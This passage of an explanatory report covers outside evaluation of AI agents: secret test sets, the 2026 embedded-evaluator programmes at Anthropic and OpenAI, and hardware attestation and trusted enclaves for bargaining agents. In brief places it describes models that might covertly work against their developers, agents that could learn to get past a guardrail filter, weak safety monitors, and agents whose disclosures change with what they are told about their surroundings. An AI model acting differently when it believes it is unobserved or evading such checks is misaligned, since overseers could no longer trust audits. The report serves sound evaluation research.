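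Short testing windows are a separate problem, because an evaluator with less than a week can run existing tests but has little time to write new ones for a particular model, investigate odd results or correct mistakes. Charnock and colleagues' longest category for testing time is more than 20 working days. Longer evaluations take up more of the developer's staff time and can delay a release, so a developer under competitive pressure has a reason to keep them short.

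Developers also have legitimate reasons for caution. An evaluator with word probabilities could work out details of a model's design, and one with access to its safety filters may learn how to bypass them. Someone who works with several developers could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think developers can largely contain these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, records of every file opened, and on-site rooms where auditors read documents. They also suggest interfaces that let evaluators analyse a model's internals without receiving the weights.

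### Keeping the tests secret from the developer

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret from the agent's owner. Suppose an agent lies in 50 out of 1,000 kinds of situation, and an auditor tests 200 kinds and finds ten lies. If the owner sees the questions and fixes only those ten faults, the same test will find nothing next time, even though the agent still lies in the other 40 kinds. A new random sample of 200 kinds would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing all 40.

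An evaluator who works through the developer's interface sends the developer every question, and publication rules can reveal more. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors, published in September 2026, include time to fix problems before findings are published. That is sensible for a security hole that others could exploit, but when the fault is in the agent's conduct, it also lets the developer fix the reported example and leave the general fault in place.

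Bucknall, Trager and Osborne therefore argue that effective evaluation needs mutual privacy, which protects the developer's secrets from the evaluator and the evaluator's tests from the developer. One possible tool is a secure enclave, an isolated part of a computer where the developer would load the model and the evaluator would load the tests. Neither could see what the other had loaded, and only the results they had agreed to share would leave the enclave. Another is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a developer prove a statement about a model without revealing the model.

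These tools aren't yet ready for routine use on the largest models. Charnock and colleagues report that enclaves still need all parties to be online at the same time, and that the tools probably need to handle large computations more efficiently. Mutual privacy also conflicts somewhat with the deeper access that METR and Apollo want, because an enclave releases only results agreed in advance, while investigators often have to follow up unexpected findings by examining documents and training data and talking to staff.

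### What became of the September pledges

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give evaluators "employee-like access". Later that month, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship between companies and evaluators, in which evaluators have no uniform rules to rely on.

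Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two companies already ran a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. METR, by contrast, accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it access and free use of their models.

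Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun to receive employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff got company laptops, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it considers a removal justified.

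METR is the only evaluator with this much access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic has two lower tiers, and that evaluators in the lowest still need its permission to publish. METR can learn far more than a buyer could from a copy of a model, but working on Anthropic's laptops may make it harder for METR to keep its tests secret.

In a separate project at Anthropic, which began before the pledge, METR saw internal data and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was accelerating the company's research. It concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as fast as a year earlier. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so the public can read METR's conclusion but can't check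 it against that evidence.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them as a way to avoid giving competitors a roadmap. This resembles the $700 seller's dilemma, with rival developers in place of buyers. The redactions let the auditor see the evidence without revealing it to rivals, but everyone else had to trust the auditor.

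The access did allow METR to disagree with Anthropic in public. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Depending on the project, they can see unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will study whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps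 in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

This is more than most evaluators have had, but it falls short of what Altman promised. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds such as security or intellectual property, and that METR's project is narrower than METR had proposed. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale says that Apollo's staff can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved, and that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak with other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026),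 in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme doesn't meet the September pledge.

Employees may also be reluctant to talk. Before the announcement, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to evaluators.

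## Can the agent be protected without making it opaque?

Overseers would need less special access if the owner had no reason to hide anything from counterparties. The owner can partly remove that reason by repairing the agent's weaknesses, committing the agent to a price, or preventing counterparties from running copies of it.

### Repairing cycles and other weaknesses

A trader can take money from an agent with cyclic preferences because the agent counts every losing swap as an improvement. The owner can fix this by giving each good a single dollar value and allowing a swap only if the agent gains more value than it pays. If a series of swaps brings the agent back to the good it started with, its gains and losses in value cancel out. Since the agent gained more value than it paid in each swap, the trader must have lost money overall. This holds even if the trader knows the value of every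 good.

A language model may not apply such a list reliably, so a separate program should check each swap. A cruder fix would block any swap that returns the agent to a good it held before, but with less money than it had then. With 20 goods and $1 swaps, the agent could then lose at most $19.

Training an agent to ignore false deadlines is a less certain repair, because it may not work for deadlines that nobody tested.

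Even an agent with consistent values has reservation prices. If it holds a good worth $30 to it and wants one worth $50, a trader who knows this can charge $19 for the swap. The seller's $700 limit likewise reflects what the goods are worth to its owner. Raising the limit would lose profitable sales, and lowering it would allow sales at a loss.

*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) gives an example in which a coherent customer pays more because of what a purchase revealed. The customer can buy one pill on each of two days, and the seller knows only that the customer values a pill at between $0 and $100 (the paper's numbers, scaled up). In equilibrium, the seller charges $30 on the first day. If the customer buys, the seller infers that they value a pill at $60 or more and charges $60 the next day. Otherwise the price stays at $30. A customer who values a pill at $90 buys on both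 days and pays twice as much on the second, although neither purchase was a mistake.

### Committing to a price of $800

Suppose the owner programs the agent to sell at $800 and refuse anything less. The ten-question search now finds $800, and the best option for a buyer who values the goods at $900 is to pay it. The agent doesn't need to contain the $700 figure, so no probe, leaked instruction or stolen credential can reveal it.

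A human seller may bluff about a final price, but a buyer can test a copy of this agent to confirm that it refuses $799. Kovařík and colleagues show that if simulating in itself adds to the simulator's payoff, the simulated player in effect moves first and the simulator has to respond. In one of their examples, the simulated player can be soft or firm. Being soft gives it a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so without simulation it is soft and gets 1, while the other player gets 2. If the other player always simulates it, being firm is better, and the payoffs are reversed. The simulator then gets 1 instead of the 2 it would have got if it could not simulate.

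With this commitment, the seller loses every buyer who values the goods between $700 and $800. If buyers' valuations are spread evenly from $700 to $900, the average results per interested buyer are as follows.

| Posted price | Share who buy | Seller's gain | Gain lost in missed sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| $701 | 99.5% | $1.00 | Under $0.01 |
| $750 | 75% | $37.50 | $6.25 |
| $800 | 50% | $50.00 | $25.00 |
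| $850 | 25% | $37.50 | $56.25 |

At $800, the seller gains $50 on average, which is much more than the $1 it would get from buyers who know its limit and the same as it would get by splitting every surplus evenly. The buyers' average gain falls from $50 to $25.

A badly chosen price costs the seller money too. If nine buyers in ten valued the goods at $780 and the tenth at $900, a posted price of $800 would earn the seller $10 per buyer on average, while a price of $780 would earn $80. Posted prices also work better for a used bicycle than for a freight contract with many negotiable terms.

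A copy shows that the agent is firm, but not that its owner is. After a week without a sale, the owner may want to replace the agent with one that accepts $760, and a buyer who expects this will wait. The owner therefore needs to bind itself too, for example by selling through a marketplace that allows price changes only once a month.

Schlegel and Sun use a model by Abreu and Gul to describe what can happen when neither side can show that it is committed. A buyer values a carpet at $12,000 and the vendor values it at $2,000. The buyer offers $4,000, the vendor asks $10,000, and each waits for the other to give in. If each has a 10% chance of being truly stubborn and delay costs 5% a day, the standoff can last 138 days by the model's formula. Each side expects to gain only $2,000, the amount it would get by giving in immediately, so delay wastes most of the $10,000 surplus.

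In one equilibrium, the buyer avoids this by visibly making itself forget how long it has waited. The vendor sees that waiting won't change the buyer's mind, and sells for $4,000. An agent could have the same advantage if its copies show that it ignores delay. But if both sides send such agents with incompatible prices, they never trade.

### Programs that the buyer can run only once

An owner who wants to negotiate can instead try to prevent buyers from running copies of the agent, using the same kind of secure enclave that could keep audits private. Such an enclave, also called a trusted execution environment (TEE), encrypts a program's memory while the program runs. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that a TEE protects the program even from the operating system and the owner of the hardware. A TEE also supports remote attestation, in which the chip computes a hash of the program and signs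 it with a secret key. Someone elsewhere can then check the signature and compare the hash with the hash of the program they expected.

An owner who hosts the agent can keep the program from buyers just by limiting their sessions, without a trusted execution environment (TEE). A TEE is useful when the agent runs on someone else's computer, or when others want proof of which agent the owner is running.

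*One-Time Programs* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2008) proposes a stricter protection. A one-time program gives its user the answer for one input of their choice and reveals nothing else about itself. A *k*-time program does this for *k* inputs. Software alone can't achieve this, because a user can copy it and run it again.

Their solution adds simple memory devices to the software. Each device stores two keys. The user enters a 0 or a 1, and the device releases the matching key and never releases the other. A price from $0 to $1,023 takes ten binary digits, so in the simplest version a bargaining program would come with ten devices. The buyer enters one price and gets ten of the twenty keys, which unlock the program's answer to that price only.

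Even a perfect *k*-time program protects the seller's $700 limit only if *k* is small. Six yes-or-no answers would narrow 1,024 possible limits to 16. If the buyer gets only one binding offer, it has to guess the limit. If it values the goods at $900 and thinks the limit is equally likely to be anywhere from $600 to $900, its best offer is $750. The seller then gains $50 instead of $1, but a seller with a limit of $800 would lose the sale.

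A Few Thoughts on Cryptographic Engineering's *One-Time Programs* (2022) says that the devices one-time programs require don't exist as products, and describes an attempt to replace them with hardware already in phones and cloud services. *Query-Limited RAM Programs and their Applications* (2026) develops the theory for quantum programs, which are even further from commercial use. A TEE is a more direct option. *One-Time Programs made Practical* (2019) notes that implementing one-time programs with trusted execution is straightforward, and that the user can be limited to a single sequence of moves rather than one question. That limit suits a negotiation with several rounds.

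### Bargaining inside protected hardware

Two papers from 2025 apply these ideas to bargaining agents. Schlegel and Sun study conditional recall, the ability to commit to forgetting chosen information. A TEE can make that commitment credible by deleting the information. In their pill example, a seller who forgets the customer overnight charges $50 each day and earns $50 on average over the two days. A seller who remembers earns $45, because customers avoid buying on the first day to keep the second day's price down. (The published calculation swaps two probabilities, but its total is right.) The customer gains less from a forgetful seller, $25 on average instead of $32.50, so the commitment to forget benefits the seller here rather than protecting the customer.

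In *NDAI*, Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) consider an inventor who must reveal an idea to attract an investor, who could then use it without paying. Both send AI agents into a TEE, where the inventor's agent discloses the idea. The TEE releases the idea and the payment together if the agents agree, and deletes the session if they don't. Suppose the idea is worth $100 with the investor's help and $40 without it. In the model, the agents agree on a price of $70, which leaves the inventor and the investor each $30 better off than without a deal.

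The model allows for agents that make mistakes. A spending limit on the investor's agent caps overpayment, and the inventor's agent rejects offers that are too low. In one example without a spending limit, random payment errors of up to 0.4 of the idea's maximum value eliminate the investor's expected gain. With the limit, the maximum error must reach 0.6 to have the same effect.

The same arrangement would let the $700 seller's agent discuss its limit freely with the buyer's agent. If the buyer's agent reports a valuation of $900 and they split the difference, they settle at $800. But the buyer can then work out the seller's limit from the price. The buyer could also pay only $710 by telling its own agent that the goods are worth $720. As with the deposits, a buyer who can keep opening new sessions can raise its reported valuation until a deal goes through. The TEE keeps the conversation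 private, but the owner still needs rules about how the agents bargain and how often.

### Testing outside, trading inside

The auditor can test an ordinary copy outside the TEE, with as many resets as needed, and record the hash of its weights and code. Attestation then shows whether the protected agent has the same hash. This lets the auditor send queries that the buyer can't, without the agent having to recognise either of them.

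In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a version that also runs the audit inside a TEE, to keep both the model and the tests private. The TEE then publishes a signed record linking the result to the model's hash. When a customer connects later, a TEE checks that it has loaded the same model and attaches proof of this to each answer. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) proposes a similar scheme for an agent's code, in which a language model inside the TEE inspects the code and publishes a score tied to the code's hash.

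Schnabl and colleagues' prototype was slow and expensive. It ran a compressed version of a small model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, at 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, compared with 202 on an unprotected graphics processor. The cost per 100,000 tokens was $5.80 inside the TEE, $2.61 on comparable unprotected processors and $0.12 on the graphics processor. Most of the difference came from not using a graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect versions that use one to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

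### What the hash covers

Like the hashes that Su and colleagues tested, attestation misses changes to anything the hash doesn't cover, such as an instruction the owner later adds telling the agent to lie about rust. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) checks the model, a list of approved tools and the standing instructions just before each run, but only in a simulation, and it doesn't recheck agents that the request reaches later. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) also measures the agent's policy, the user's input and add-ons to the model.

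Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) deliberately leave more out of the measurement in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. Their TEE measures a public program that filters everything the agent says and does, and the owner loads the private agent afterwards. Customers get proof that the filter ran, but the agent could still have learned to get past it. Jin and colleagues warn against presenting this as proof of safety.

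They suggest restricting what the owner loads later to text that can't run as code. For the $700 seller, the owner could go further and allow only a number. The hash would cover the instructions with a blank where the price limit goes, and the program would reject anything but a whole number from $0 to $1,023. The auditor could then test a copy that has an invented limit of $430 but the same hash as the live agent. This doesn't work for data that arrives during the sale, such as web pages and customers' messages. The auditor can only test how the agent responds to examples of those.

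### Agents restored from checkpoints

Attestation shows which program is running, but not whether someone has already run it. Whoever controls the computer might save the agent's state before the negotiation and restore it after each answer. They would then have a resettable copy again.

Many agent systems let users restore an agent from a snapshot to recover from errors. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, E2B, in which a single snapshot can start several instances of an agent. Restoring an agent can also undo what was approved while leaving the approval in place. In the paper's example, a coding agent removes malware from some files and records a clean scan. Restoring only the files brings the malware back, but the agent still has the record of the clean scan. An owner could similarly restore an agent's old instructions and keep the certificate issued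 for the new ones, so the TEE needs to check the hash again after every restoration.

One defense against repeated runs is to keep the count where restoring the agent can't reset it. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested restored agents that still held a single-use approval. Both attempts to reuse the approval succeeded when the server checked only its signature, but the server rejected every reuse when it kept its own list of used approvals. A server run by the seller's owner could likewise issue one permit per negotiation and refuse to accept it twice.

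This still requires the owner to know who is asking for permits. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, each session starts with empty memory to keep earlier users' data private, so a buyer with 20 accounts could get 20 fresh agents. It is harder to stop people from learning about the agent gradually. A regular customer learns from real sales, as Rani's prediction models did, and anyone can practise on a public model from the same family to find out how the agent tends to haggle.

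### When the hardware fails

Goldwasser and colleagues preferred simple memory devices to a fully protected processor because complex processors can leak secrets through side channels, such as patterns of memory access. Recent attacks support that concern. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail, which defeats the latest protections from all three major chipmakers. The attacker places a small device between a memory chip and its slot and takes control of the operating system. SC Media reports that the parts are cheap, that the attack can extract attestation keys, and that neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted a root attestation key from an earlier generation of AMD processors.

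A buyer who hosts the agent could use such an attack to read the $700 limit. An owner who hosts it could use a stolen key to sign a false attestation, showing the auditor the hash of an honest agent while running a dishonest one. Because both parties could gain from breaking the TEE, a neutral cloud provider is a safer host than either.

Stephenson and colleagues suggest dividing a secret among several providers, so that *k* of them would have to collude to steal it. Let *p* be the chance of detecting each breach and *C* the penalty. A secret is safe in their model if it is worth no more than

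kC × [1 − (1 − p)ᵏ] / (1 − p)ᵏ.

With a 50% chance of detection and a $1 million penalty, one provider can protect a secret worth $1 million, and three can protect one worth $21 million. This is more than enough for a price limit if detection is that likely, but an attack that leaves no trace would have almost no chance of being detected.

Audits can also use several kinds of TEE. Schnabl and colleagues point out that this makes results harder to forge but secrets easier to steal. If an audit runs in full on three kinds, each with an independent 5% chance of being broken, an attacker has about a 0.01% chance of being able to forge all three results, but a 14% chance of being able to steal the model from at least one.

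### Does the agent know where it is?

Two agents with matching hashes are the same program, but they may still behave differently in different surroundings. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) gave ten models the role of an inventor's agent and told them whether they were in a TEE. In some conditions, the agent could also call a tool that reported whether attestation had passed. Over 2,000 runs, another model scored how much of the invention the agent disclosed, on a scale from 0 to 1.

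| What the agent was told | Average of ten models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not in a TEE | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| In a TEE | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| In a TEE, attestation passed | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| In a TEE, attestation failed | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

An auditor who tested Sonnet 4.6 without the attestation tool would have seen less than half of what it disclosed when attestation passed. Gemini 2.5 Flash disclosed less when attestation passed than it did without the tool. All ten models disclosed less when attestation failed.

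None of the agents ran in a TEE, and the attestations were fake. This suggests a partial solution, because a model can't detect its hardware directly and depends on the text it receives. The owner can leave attestation to the surrounding software and give the model the same text inside and outside the TEE. The auditor then has to make only the rest of the test realistic, such as the payments and the customers' messages. If the agent needs to see an attestation, the auditor can supply a convincing imitation, as Bottazzi and Park did, unless other software checks the signature.

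### Sales that leave no record

Deleting failed negotiations also leaves auditors without logs of real use. If two sellers' agents discussed fixing prices in a TEE and then ended the session without a deal, no transcript would remain. Bottazzi and Park ran into this problem in their research. They couldn't see how to measure disclosure in a real deployment, where outsiders can't observe the agents' messages.

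The program in the TEE could encrypt each transcript so that only an auditor can read it, but buyers would have to trust the auditor with their limits. Or a monitoring model inside the TEE could read each conversation, release only a warning, and then delete the conversation. This would protect both sides' prices, but the auditor would depend on the monitor's accuracy. Jin and colleagues tested the filter Llama Guard 3 on unsafe content, though not on price-fixing. It caught 54% of unsafe examples, and 41% of its warnings were false.
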